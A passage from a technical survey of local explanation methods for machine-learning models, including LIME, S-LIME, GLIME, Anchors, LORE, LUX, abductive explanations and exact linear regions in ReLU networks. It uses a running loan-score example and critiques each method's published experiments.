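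Garreau and von Luxburg observed such a change in a smooth non-linear model trained on wine data. They ran LIME 100 times at each of many widths, with 1,000 samples per run, and one of the four coefficients they plotted crossed zero as the width changed. Depending on the width, a user would conclude that the feature raised or lowered the prediction.

As the kernel gets very wide, all samples have nearly the same weight and the coefficients approach fixed values. For four bins, each value is 4/3 times the difference between the model's average output in the instance's bin and its average output overall. The explanation then compares averages over the full range of the data. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths because coefficients behave erratically at small ones, and they find the default, which grows with the square root of the number of features, satisfactory. However, large widths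 lose much of the locality that the kernel was meant to provide.

At very small kernel widths, all the coefficients in their experiment shrank to zero. The ridge penalty in LIME's code is a more likely cause than their general formula, which they use to explain the result. That explanation can't hold for every model, because their formula for a linear model doesn't contain the kernel width. The penalty's strength is fixed, so when nearly every sample has a negligible weight, the fit reduces the penalty by setting the coefficients close to zero. A coefficient of zero from a narrow kernel is therefore not evidence that a feature is unimportant.

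The result for linear models also shows that, under the default sampling, no kernel width can make a coefficient vanish, although the number of bins can. In the earlier analysis, a width of 0.53 made one coefficient vanish only because the sampling was simplified. In one experiment, every feature was spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the instance was near the middle. Going from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero, because the middle bin has the same mean as the other four combined.

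No kernel width makes LIME explain x2 correctly for the loan applicant. Suppose LIME divides each feature into quarters and spreads its samples evenly within each bin. Without a penalty, the coefficient for x1 ranges from 0.64 with the narrowest kernel to 0.58 with the widest, and the coefficient for x2 ranges from −0.03 to −0.08. The x2 coefficient is negative for the same reason as the Shapley value for x2. Both methods compare her x2 with extreme values that produce higher scores, and even the narrowest kernel doesn't exclude those values.

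### Samples that resemble no real input

LIME draws each feature independently, even when the features are strongly correlated in the data. If a medical dataset contains height and weight, some samples will combine the height of a tall adult with the weight of a child. In the table of slopes, 18% of the samples from the wider normal distribution fall outside the unit square, where no applicant can be. A model can behave differently on synthetic samples than on real inputs.

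*Explaining any black box model using real data* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) argues that sampling from regions without data can make an explanation arbitrary. In its example, every data point lies near one of two lines, x2 = −1 or x2 = 1. Two classifiers can agree on all of these points and still have differently shaped boundaries in the empty space between the lines. An explanation fitted to samples from that space may then give x2 a large weight for one classifier and a small weight for the other.

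Björklund and colleagues grant that an explanation based on these samples is perfectly accurate for the model, but they doubt that it is relevant to a user who will never see such inputs. Its relevance depends on the user. A loan applicant doesn't need to know what the model does outside the usual data, but an engineer checking how it handles faulty sensor readings does.

SLISE uses only real data items. It looks for a linear formula that passes exactly through the instance's prediction and comes within a tolerance ε of the model's output for as many other items as possible. Items that don't match don't affect the slopes. The matching items form the neighbourhood, which is therefore found by the fit instead of being chosen in advance. Finding the best set exactly is computationally intractable, so SLISE starts with a smoothed version of the problem and gradually sharpens it.

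If applicants are spread evenly over the square and ε is very small, the best formula for our applicant is 2x1 − 1. It matches everyone with x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 > 1, a quarter of all applicants. This group includes someone at (0.99, 0.05), who is 0.58 away from her, but not someone at (0.68, 0.72), who is only 0.17 away. So distance is a poor guide to whether the lender uses the same formula for two applicants.

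SLISE still requires choosing a tolerance, ε, and a larger ε gives a more general explanation. Björklund and colleagues chose values at which a formula fitted to a whole dataset matched about half of its items, which is hardly local. The explanation also depends on the data SLISE is given. To find out how a digit classifier distinguishes 2s from 3s, they suggest using only images of those two digits.

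*MASALA* (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) also fits its surrogate to real data, in regions where the model seems to follow a steady trend. For each feature separately, it fits a small linear regression of the model's predictions on that feature around each data point, then groups points with similar trends, feature values and data density. The groups divide the feature's range into intervals, and the procedure sets their number. The neighbourhood consists of all training points that share the instance's interval on every feature, and the explanation is a linear regression on those points.

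Treating the features separately is a serious restriction, because intervals on separate axes can't follow a diagonal line such as x1 = x2. Suppose MASALA split both of the loan features at 0.5. The applicant's neighbourhood would be the top right quarter of the square, which that line crosses. The best linear fit there has slopes of 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, so the explanation would give x2 an effect that it doesn't have near the applicant.

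Anwar and colleagues tested MASALA on two models. One predicted the remaining life of aircraft engines from nearly 46,000 records of 218 engines, and the other predicted air temperature from 19,138 hourly observations at Heathrow Airport. They report that MASALA had better fidelity than both LIME and CHILLI, a variant of LIME that generates samples resembling the training data. But they measured fidelity as the surrogate's error at the instance being explained, averaged over 20 instances, so Plumb and colleagues' objection to testing only at the instance applies here too.

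### Sampling at the decision boundary

For a classifier, the samples that matter most may be near the boundary where the predicted class changes. Another loan applicant, at (0.4, 0.5), has a score of 0, as does every applicant within 0.07 of her, so a surrogate fitted there has slopes of zero. Those slopes are accurate but don't show her how to get a loan. The nearest point where the lender would approve her is (0.75, 0.5), and the boundary around that point is the line x1 = 0.75. Samples from both sides of it would show that she needs a higher x1.

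In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) proposed a method that searches in ever larger spheres around the instance until it finds a point that the model puts in another class. It then draws samples evenly from a ball around that point and fits a surrogate to the model's predicted classes.

Laugel and colleagues were responding to a problem with LIME, which they demonstrated on a dataset shaped like two interlocking crescents. The boundary of their random forest curved between the crescents, so its direction varied from place to place. But LIME's linear boundaries for three scattered instances had similar slopes, close to that of a single line through the whole dataset. The researchers concluded that features with an influence everywhere were hiding those that mattered locally. Narrowing the kernel helped but did not solve the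 problem.

To measure this, they checked how well each surrogate predicted the model's classes at points spread evenly in a ball around the instance. The ball's radius was 5% of the distance from the instance to the farthest point in the dataset. The scores below are AUC values, where 1 means the surrogate separates the classes perfectly and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, width tuned for the dataset | Boundary samples |
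|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the width accounts for nearly all of the gain on the crescents but very little on the four real datasets. The comparison is less informative about instances far from any boundary, because AUC is undefined in a ball where the model predicts only one class. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that their measure works poorly if the ball is too small to reach the boundary.

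*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) places the samples more precisely. It first adds noise to the instance to get a set of nearby points. For each one, it runs an adversarial attack, a search for a very small change that makes the model predict a different class. It then attacks the resulting point to bring it back to the original class. The two attacked points form a pair close to the boundary, with one point on either side. A logistic regression on all the pairs gives the explanation.

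ABLE was tested with four attacks on 18 models, made by training three kinds of neural network on each of six public datasets. The best of the four versions had a higher R² than LIME and three of its variants on 16 of the 18 models. By itself, the version based on the PGD attack beat all four competitors on 15. Its average R² was 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME and 0.612 for the best competitor. PGD needs the model's gradients, but a version that only queries the model for outputs still averaged 0.831.

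These averages overstate ABLE's advantage, because Khadka and colleagues tested each method on its own neighbourhood. ABLE's test points were within 0.2 of the instance, on features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, while LIME's came from its much wider sampling. A linear formula usually fits better in a small region. Region size may not explain all of ABLE's advantage, since enlarging its radius from 0.2 to 1 lowered its average R² only from 0.908 to 0.890. A fair comparison would score all the methods on the same points.

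ABLE can also produce inputs that don't exist. Khadka and colleagues converted categories into numbers before adding noise, so a sample from their mushroom dataset, whose 22 features are all categories, may have a colour value between two codes. When they changed the instance slightly, ABLE's list of the five most important features was more stable than any competitor's on eight models and tied for most stable on four.

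Boundary samples describe how the model behaves near the boundary, which can differ from how it behaves around the instance. For the applicant at (0.4, 0.5), they describe the lender's behaviour 0.35 away from her, while the zero slopes still correctly describe the effect of small changes. Boundary sampling also doesn't work for models that predict a quantity, such as the temperature at Heathrow, because they have no boundary.

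### Why repeated runs disagree

Even with a fixed neighbourhood, LIME draws new random samples on every run. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on a single case from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, drawing 1,000 samples and selecting the five most important features each time. Only three features appeared in all 100 lists, and their order varied.

Narrow kernels make this worse because few samples have enough weight to affect the fit. If LIME spread 5,000 samples evenly over the unit square, about 300 of them would fall within 0.14 of our first applicant. With ten features instead of two, only about one sample in 135 million would fall that close to an instance in the middle of every feature's range.

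The same thing happens when LIME switches parts of an image on and off. Suppose an image has 20 superpixels, LIME keeps each with probability ½, and a variant with k superpixels missing has a weight of exp(−k/σ²). A standard estimate of the effective sample size, the equivalent number of equally weighted samples, is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. With σ = 1, 5,000 variants have an effective sample size of about 104.

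Tan and colleagues calculate that, at LIME's default width for images (σ = 0.25), a variant missing half of its 20 superpixels has a weight of about 10^−70, and one missing a single superpixel about 10^−7. Only about 2 variants in 100,000 have at most one superpixel missing. With weights this small, the ridge penalty dominates, as it does for tabular data, so the coefficients are close to zero and their ranking depends largely on chance.

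These extreme figures come from a distance that counts missing superpixels. With cosine distance, which LIME uses for texts, a variant missing half its parts is at distance 0.29 from the instance and has a weight of about 0.25 at the same σ. A kernel width therefore means little unless the distance is also stated.

Fixing the random seed hides the sampling error in an explanation without reducing it, because the software then draws the same samples every time and produces exactly the same explanation.

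### Deciding how many samples to draw

LIME's Lasso adds features one at a time, picking the one most correlated with the part of the output that the surrogate doesn't yet explain. If two candidates have nearly equal correlations, a new set of samples may change which one it picks. S-LIME therefore increases the number of samples until another run would probably choose the same features.

Zhou and colleagues test for this at every step. Let ĉ1 and ĉ2 be the two highest correlations, each an average over n samples, and let s be the standard deviation of a single sample's contribution to the gap between them. For large n, the gap in a second run is approximately normal, with mean ĉ1 − ĉ2 and variance 2s²/n. The factor of 2 is there because both runs contain sampling error. The method accepts the leading feature if

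ĉ1 − ĉ2 > z √(2s²/n)

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Otherwise it multiplies n by the square of the ratio between the right side and the left, then starts again. With a gap of 0.02, s = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the right side is 0.037, so S-LIME would increase n to about 3,400.

The procedure needs an upper limit on the number of samples because some features are exactly tied. Near an applicant at (0.6, 0.8), the loan score is x1 + x2 − 1, so both features have a slope of 1. No number of samples from a small circle around her would settle which feature comes first. It would be better to tell the user that the two are tied than to give either order.

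Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They ran each method 20 times per instance and calculated the average index for the top feature, the top two and so on up to five. On the breast cancer case, LIME scored 0.61 for the top feature and 1 for the top two, which means that the same two features always ranked highest but their order varied between runs. S-LIME, with up to 10,000 samples, scored 1 for each list up to the top four and 0.85 for the top five.

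The hardest test was a neural network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, a total of 600 features. For two patients, LIME's scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.37 with 1,000 samples, while S-LIME's ranged from 0.78 to 1 with up to 100,000. The comparison shows that LIME needed many more samples here, and S-LIME's contribution is to estimate how many.

More agreement between runs doesn't make an explanation faithful, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear formula with a few features may not suit such a network at all. They also tested S-LIME on a known function containing the term 10 sin(πx1x2), at a point where x1 = 0.51 and x2 = 0.49. It chose the same features in the same order every time. The paper gives the correct order as x1 before x2, but the slope at that point is larger for x2 (11.3) than for x1 (10.9). The Jaccard index wouldn't reveal such a mistake, because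 it only compares the runs with one another.

Too few samples can also distort research on LIME's other weaknesses. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, studied how much LIME's explanations of text classifiers change when someone rewords the text. They first measured how much the explanations change when the text stays the same. For three language models, they compared LIME's explanation at its default of 5,000 samples with explanations based on 1,000 to 7,000 samples.

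The average similarity was 71.5% on film reviews and 82% and 84% on two other collections of texts. It was lower for longer documents, which have more words for the surrogate to assign weights to. For the film reviews, small changes in the number of samples made a large difference when there were fewer than about 4,000 samples, and the explanations became more stable as the number rose.

An earlier study of rewording had used only 500 samples. Burger and colleagues conclude that this greatly exaggerated LIME's instability, because much of the change in the explanations would have occurred without any rewording. Any experiment on changed inputs also needs to measure how much explanations vary between runs on the same input, or it will count poor repeatability as poor stability.

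### Drawing samples where the weight is

Rather than drawing more samples, GLIME draws them from a better distribution. LIME samples evenly and then applies the kernel, so most of its queries to the model are nearly wasted. One version, GLIME-Binomial, puts the kernel into the sampling by keeping each superpixel with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

and giving every variant the same weight. With σ = 1, this probability is 0.73, so a variant of an image with 20 superpixels loses about five of them on average instead of ten. Both methods approach the same coefficients as the number of samples grows, provided that the strength of the penalty is adjusted to match.

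Tan and colleagues prove how many samples are enough for LIME and GLIME-Binomial each to come within a chosen error of its limit with high probability. For d superpixels, this number grows as d⁹ × 2^(8d) × exp(8/σ²) for LIME and d⁵ × exp(4/σ²) for GLIME-Binomial. They conclude that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster, but the theorems don't quite establish this, because LIME might need far fewer samples than its bound. The weights are better evidence, because at σ = 1 all 5,000 of GLIME-Binomial's variants count equally, while LIME's 5,000 count for about as much as 104 equally weighted ones.

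The experiments explained predictions for 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and compared the 20 most important superpixels across ten random seeds. At σ = 0.25, LIME's Jaccard index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, whereas GLIME-Binomial gave consistent results with 200 to 400. Removing the kernel from LIME also made it more repeatable at small widths, which supports the view that tiny weights cause the instability.

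But GLIME-Binomial's result at σ = 0.25 is suspicious. By the formula above, it removes a given superpixel with a probability of about 1 in 9 million at this width. For an image with 20 superpixels, only about one sample in 440,000 would differ from the original, so 400 samples would almost certainly be 400 copies of the same image. The fit would then give every superpixel the same coefficient, and code that breaks ties in a fixed way would return the same list on every run. If the experiment followed the formula, we can't learn anything about which superpixels matter from the agreement at σ = 0.25. The problem disappears at larger widths. At σ = 0.5, about 30% of the samples would lack at least one superpixel, and GLIME-Binomial was still more repeatable than LIME.

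GLIME-Gauss, another version, adds normally distributed noise to the image instead of switching superpixels on and off. It too gave consistent results with 200 to 400 samples at σ = 0.25. It doesn't need a replacement colour for missing superpixels, so its explanations don't depend on that choice. But with more samples, they converge to a different result from LIME's, because GLIME-Gauss measures how the model responds to slight noise rather than to the removal of whole patches.

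## Rules and boxes that hold around an instance

A linear surrogate doesn't show which inputs it applies to, so readers can easily use it on the wrong ones. LIME may explain a positive rating of "This movie is not bad" by giving "not" a positive weight. A reader may then expect "not" to raise the rating of "This movie is not good" too. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) addresses this weakness of their earlier method by using if-then rules as explanations. Their rule for the first sentence is that texts containing both "not" and "bad" get a positive rating. The rule doesn't apply to texts that lack either word.

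For numerical features, the rule is a box with sides parallel to the axes. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes that it is easy to check whether another input lies inside the box.

### How Anchors finds a rule

Let D be a distribution over altered versions of the instance x, and let A be a rule that x satisfies. The *precision* of A is the probability that f(z) = f(x) when z is drawn from D and satisfies A. Anchors defines the *coverage* of A as the probability that a z drawn from D satisfies A. A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which was 0.95 in the experiments, and Anchors searches for the anchor with the greatest coverage. A 2016 precursor, *Nothing Else Matters*, searched for the shortest anchor instead.

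Nobody can calculate the precision exactly for an arbitrary black box, so Anchors estimates it from samples and requires only that

P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

with δ = 0.05. The search starts from an empty rule, which every input satisfies. In each round it extends the current rules by one condition that is true of the instance, and keeps the ten candidates with the highest estimated precision. If some of them qualify as anchors, it remembers the one with the greatest coverage. It then drops any candidate that doesn't cover more than this anchor, because further conditions can only shrink a rule's coverage. The search ends when no candidates remain. It always finds an anchor, since a rule that fixes every feature at the instance's value has a precision of 1.

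Most of the computation goes into estimating precision. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each play is a sample that satisfies the rule. The reward is 1 if the model makes the same prediction for the sample as for x, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm called KL-LUCB keeps upper and lower confidence bounds on each candidate's precision. To find the single best rule, it repeatedly samples from the candidate with the highest estimated precision and from whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops when that upper bound is no more than 0.1 above the first candidate's lower bound. This way, it uses few queries on clearly bad candidates.

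Anchors then samples from the chosen rule until the bounds place its precision above or below τ. The number of samples needed can vary widely. If a rule's precision were only 0.95, the chance that 59 samples would all match the instance's prediction would be just under 5%, so 59 matches out of 59 are fairly convincing evidence that the precision is higher. By a rough calculation, telling a precision of 0.94 from 0.95 with similar confidence would take about 1,500 samples.

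### Rules for the loan applicant

Take the applicant at (0.8, 0.6) again, and suppose that applicants are spread evenly over the unit square. The lender approves 31% of them.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 0.31 | 1 |
| x2 at least 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| x1 at least 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| x1 at least 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| x1 at least 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

With τ = 0.95, only "x1 at least 0.75" qualifies. No combination of two conditions from the table covers more than 25% of applicants, so the search stops there. With τ = 0.9, Anchors would return "x1 at least 0.7", which covers more applicants, and with τ = 0.6 it would return "x1 at least 0.5". All three rules have one condition, so a search for the shortest rule would rank them equally.

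If the rule could use any number as its cut-off, the best anchor for τ = 0.95 would be "x1 at least 0.724", with a coverage of 0.276. The applicants who satisfy this rule but are refused all have an x1 between 0.724 and 0.75, and the lender refuses more than half of the applicants in that strip. For example, an applicant at (0.73, 0.5) satisfies the rule, which is 95% precise, but her score is 0.46 and the lender refuses her. Precision is an average over the box, so it can greatly overstate how reliable the rule is for people near the edge.

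Boxes also fit diagonal boundaries badly. An applicant at (0.6, 0.95) gets a loan because x1 + x2 is at least 1.5. The largest box that contains her and no refused applicant is "x1 at least 0.6 and x2 at least 0.9", which covers only 4% of applicants.

The precision of a rule depends on the distribution D as well as on the model. If every applicant's x2 were between 0.3 and 0.7, the precision of "x1 at least 0.7" would fall from 0.91 to 0.83. The precision of "x1 at least 0.75" would still be 1, because the lender approves everyone in that box.

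Ribeiro and colleagues build D differently for each kind of data. For text, they replace words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. For images, they paste another picture over the superpixels outside the rule, which they admit is unrealistic. For tables, they fix the features in the rule and take the rest from a row of real data. This keeps the correlations among the remaining features, but not their correlations with the fixed ones.

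Anchors were tested on three datasets and three types of model. Their average precision on held-out data was between 93.4% and 99.7%, and was below 95% in only two of the nine cases. LIME's formulas, applied to every test input regardless of distance, were right between 66% and 81% of the time. This is good evidence that anchors usually hold for real inputs, but many anchors apply to very few inputs. Average coverage was 28.6% for one of the loan models and only 1.1% for a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested. A small user study also favoured anchors.

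Predictions near a decision boundary can need very long rules. For one man whose predicted probability of earning over $50,000 was 0.57, the anchor had nine conditions, including his country, race, marital status and occupation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a linear explanation may be more useful in such cases.

The search can introduce errors. *A Sea of Words* (2022) reports that the word "indie" appeared in four anchors for a text model that doesn't depend on it, and conjectures that the approximate search is the cause. An exhaustive search would never include such a word, because removing it would leave the precision unchanged and increase the coverage. More recent work keeps the objective and tries to speed up the search. *MAnchors* (2025), for example, reuses and adapts earlier rules.

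### Rules from a local decision tree

LORE, which Guidotti and colleagues introduced in 2018, generates artificial neighbours of the instance, labels them with the model's predictions and fits a decision tree to them. The instance's path through the tree is the rule. Unlike Anchors, LORE also provides counterfactual rules, which describe changes that would alter the prediction. These are the paths that end in another class.

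Within 0.15 of our first applicant, a tree with one test, whether x1 is at least 0.75, reproduces the lender's decisions exactly. Its counterfactual rule is that the lender refuses applicants with an x1 below 0.75. This is correct for her as long as her x2 stays at 0.6, but it fails for 8% of these applicants, including the one at (0.6, 0.95). A tree can therefore give a rule that holds everywhere and a counterfactual rule that holds only nearby.

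Bobek and Nalepa (2024), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, criticise LORE for relying on artificial neighbours. Some branches of LORE's trees describe regions with no real data, so a counterfactual rule may recommend a combination of values that nobody could have. In their tests on synthetic datasets with 15 features, 18% of LORE's branches contained no test data, compared with 1% of LUX's.

LUX builds its neighbourhood mainly from real data. It collects nearby points from each predicted class and adds any dense cluster that overlaps them. It also generates a few extra points where the model's predictions are uncertain, although the paper's abstract says LUX doesn't generate data. LUX then grows a decision tree. It scores each split by how well the split separates the classes, multiplied by the feature's average SHAP or LIME importance. To give a counterfactual, it finds the nearest example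 in a branch that leads to another class.

LUX also allows diagonal splits that involve two features. For the applicant at (0.6, 0.95), a single split could give the rule "x1 + x2 at least 1.5". This rule has precision 1 and covers 12.5% of applicants, three times as many as the best box.

Bobek and Nalepa compared LUX with LORE, Anchors and a similar tree-based method called EXPLAN on 13 real datasets. They found no significant differences in local fidelity. They report that LUX's rules were significantly simpler, but the difference was small in practice. Averaged over the datasets, LUX's rules used 3.4 features, compared with 3.6 for LORE, 3.8 for Anchors and 4.0 for EXPLAN.

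They also rank LUX first for repeatability, but their own results make this doubtful. The features used in different runs overlapped more for Anchors (0.85) than for LUX (0.79), averaged over the 15 synthetic datasets in that test.

### Rules that hold without exception

Sampling can't rule out exceptions, but a proof can. An *abductive explanation* is a set S of features that guarantees the prediction when they keep the instance's values:

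f(z) = f(x) for every possible input z with z_i = x_i for all i in S

The set must also be minimal, so removing any feature from S would break the guarantee. For the applicant at (0.8, 0.6), the only abductive explanation is {x1}. With x1 at 0.8, her score is at least 0.6 whatever her x2 is. Fixing x2 at 0.6 isn't enough, because the lender would refuse her if her x1 were 0.

In this basic form, the explanation covers only applicants whose x1 is exactly 0.8, whereas the rule "x1 at least 0.75" covers a quarter of the population. The definition works better for categorical features, or for models made of decision trees, which only test whether a number is above or below certain thresholds. For tree models, an explanation can fix the results of those tests instead of the number itself.

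Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, compute abductive explanations for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They translate the model into logical formulas and start with a set of all the features. For each feature, a solver checks whether letting it vary could change the prediction while the other features in the set stay fixed. If not, they remove it. This takes only one solver call per feature, but it requires access to the model's internals, which Anchors doesn't need.

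Abductive explanations are often long because they must hold without exception for every combination of feature values, even unrealistic ones. The applicant at (0.6, 0.95) needs both features fixed, so her explanation includes everything in her application. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe a hypothetical loan approval where guaranteeing the decision takes six conditions, including income, citizenship and time in employment, but income and debt ratio alone would give the same decision 98% of the time.

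These explanations can also be very hard to compute. For a single decision tree, an algorithm can find a minimal set in polynomial time, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. For random forests and neural networks, finding the smallest set is harder still, and researchers believe it would remain hard even with a fast solver for NP problems. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows that even readable models can be hard to explain, and that some explanations are harder to compute for sets of if-then rules than for decision trees. These are worst-case results, and the paper also identifies restricted cases that efficient algorithms can handle.

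### Allowing a few exceptions

A probabilistic version of the definition gives shorter explanations. A set S is *δ-relevant* if

P(f(z) = f(x) given that z_i = x_i for all i in S) ≥ δ

This δ is a precision threshold, like τ in Anchors. Setting δ = 1 restores the strict guarantee when the features are categorical. The probability is the precision of S, but researchers in this field usually compute it exactly from the model's structure, assuming that all combinations of values are equally likely.

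In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) measured how much shorter explanations become when less than full certainty is required. For a spam classifier, they selected 254 emails whose exact explanations had more than seven features. The explanations averaged 10 features with full certainty, 5.1 with δ = 0.95 and 3.1 with δ = 0.9. A reader could plausibly keep three conditions in mind, but would have to accept up to one exception in ten.

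However, the probabilistic version is harder to search, because fixing another feature can lower the precision. For example, 31% of all loan applicants get the same decision as the applicant at (0.8, 0.6), but only 25% of those who share her x2 of 0.6 do. A procedure that removes features one at a time can therefore get stuck at a set where no single removal is possible but removing two features together would work. This rarely happened in the experiments of Izza and colleagues, where their procedure found a minimal set at least 96% of the time on every dataset and took about a hundredth of a second or less on average.

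They could do this because precision is easy to compute for a decision tree. Each path describes a separate region, so adding up the sizes of the regions gives the precision. For a neural network, the search has to compare many sets of features, and each comparison involves counting the inputs that keep the prediction. With d features, even guaranteeing an explanation within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest length is NP-hard, for any α above 0. With 100 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 63, which is hardly better than listing every feature.

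Koriche and colleagues avoid the exact calculation by sampling, and they extend the idea from sets of features to short linear formulas.

### Checking sampled rules against exact ones

Ignatiev and colleagues used their solver to check the explanations that Anchors and LIME gave for boosted trees. They trained a model on each of five datasets and explained its prediction for every distinct instance. They then searched the entire input space for a counterexample, an input that matches the explanation but gets a different prediction. LIME doesn't produce rules, so they treated the features it selected as the conditions of a rule.

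| Dataset | Instances | Anchors with a counterexample | LIME explanations with a counterexample | Mean length, Anchors | Mean length, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

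LIME had fewer counterexamples than Anchors on four datasets, but the comparison favoured LIME. The researchers gave LIME as many features as an exact explanation contained. On those four datasets the exact explanations were much longer than the anchors, and each extra condition excludes potential counterexamples.

A single counterexample anywhere is enough to fail this test, whereas the precision target for Anchors is only 95%. The rule "x1 at least 0.724" would meet that target and still fail the test. The percentages therefore show that a reader can't treat an anchor as a guarantee, but not how often the rules are wrong. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defends the stricter test by citing the original description of anchors, in which changes to the other features don't matter. But in the same description the prediction is only "(almost) always" the same, and the formal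 definition clearly allows exceptions.

Some of the counterexamples were also ordinary inputs. In a dataset of animals, a model classed a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors gave the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins" as the explanation. A toad in the same dataset fits this rule, but the model classed it as an amphibian. The exact explanation has six conditions, including having a tail and having no legs, which exclude the toad.

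Izza and colleagues tested more directly whether Anchors meets its precision target. They calculated the exact precision of its explanations for decision trees on seven datasets, treating all inputs as equally likely. Even when they gave Anchors uniformly distributed data, its average precision reached the 95% target on only one dataset. It was 94% on the adult income data, 65% on the spam data and 32% on a dataset of image textures.

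On the spam data, the anchors averaged 28 conditions, while exact explanations with δ = 0.95 needed 3.7 features and had a precision of 96%. A rule with 28 conditions should rarely be wrong, so Anchors probably estimated precision on samples that differed from the uniform distribution used to test it. Izza and colleagues found that its code can generate samples outside the distribution of its input data. This may also explain why the results look so much worse than those of Ribeiro and colleagues, who measured precision on real held-out data.

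## Exact linear regions inside neural networks

With access to a model's internals, which the exact rules in the previous section also required, we can read exact linear explanations out of many neural networks, without samples or a kernel. This works for networks made of ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit is active when its sum is positive. The whole network is linear within any part of input space where no unit switches between active and inactive, and these parts are called its *linear regions*.

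### From active units to a formula

Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W1, W2 and W3, and biases b1, b2 and b3. Run it on an instance and note which units are active. Let D1 be a matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for every active unit in the first layer and zeros everywhere else, and let D2 be the same for the second layer. Multiplying by D1 has the same effect as applying the ReLUs, so near the instance the network computes

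f(x) = W3 D2 (W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3

With D1 and D2 fixed, this is a linear function of x. Its slopes are the entries of the product W3 D2 W2 D1 W1, and the terms without x add up to a constant.

The same calculation gives the borders of the region. The sums in the first layer are W1 x + b1, and those in the second are W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2. Each sum is linear in x, so each unit contributes one linear inequality. Its sum must be positive if the unit is active and zero or negative if it is inactive. The region is the set of inputs that satisfy all the inequalities, which makes it a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Many of the inequalities are usually redundant because others imply them.

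A classifier normally converts its final scores into probabilities with softmax, a smooth function. Within a region, the scores are linear but the probabilities are not. The boundary between two classes is still flat there because it lies where their scores are equal.

### The loan score as a network

The loan score is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of two units, whose sums are x1 + x2 − 1 and x1 − x2. W1 has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), b1 is (−1, 0), and W2 is (1, 1). At (0.8, 0.6) the sums are 0.4 and 0.2, so both units are active and D1 is the identity matrix. The product W2 W1 is (2, 0) and the constant is −1, which gives f = 2x1 − 1. This formula holds wherever x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2.

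The two diagonals of the unit square are the lines where a unit switches. They cut the square into four triangles, each with an area of 1/4.

| Triangle | Active units | Score | Slopes | The lender approves if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | both | 2x1 − 1 | (2, 0) | x1 ≥ 0.75 |
| top | first | x1 + x2 − 1 | (1, 1) | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 |
| bottom | second | x1 − x2 | (1, −1) | x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5 |
| left | neither | 0 | (0, 0) | never |

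Our applicant is in the right triangle. Her explanation is a pair (R_x, g_x) with no error and 25% coverage, and the four rows together describe the entire model. The rows also explain why the effects of x2 conflicted in earlier sections. LIME's coefficients and the Shapley values mix scores from triangles where x2 has different slopes.

Units in later layers have bent borders. Suppose we add a second-layer unit whose sum is f − 0.5, making it active for approved applicants. It switches along the lender's decision boundary, which follows x1 + x2 = 1.5 in the top triangle, x1 = 0.75 in the right one and x1 − x2 = 0.5 in the bottom one. This boundary cuts each of these three triangles in two, so the network now has seven regions. Such a border can bend only where it meets the border of a unit in an earlier layer, as Hanin and Rolnick showed in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation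 Patterns* (2019).

They also distinguish regions with the same active units from regions with the same linear function. The two are usually the same. But if every unit in one layer is inactive, the earlier units no longer affect the output, and many patterns of active units give the same constant function.

### OpenBox

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) turned this derivation into a method called OpenBox. It goes through the training data and stores the formula and inequalities of every region that contains at least one training instance. If a new input falls in any other region, OpenBox can compute that region's formula then.

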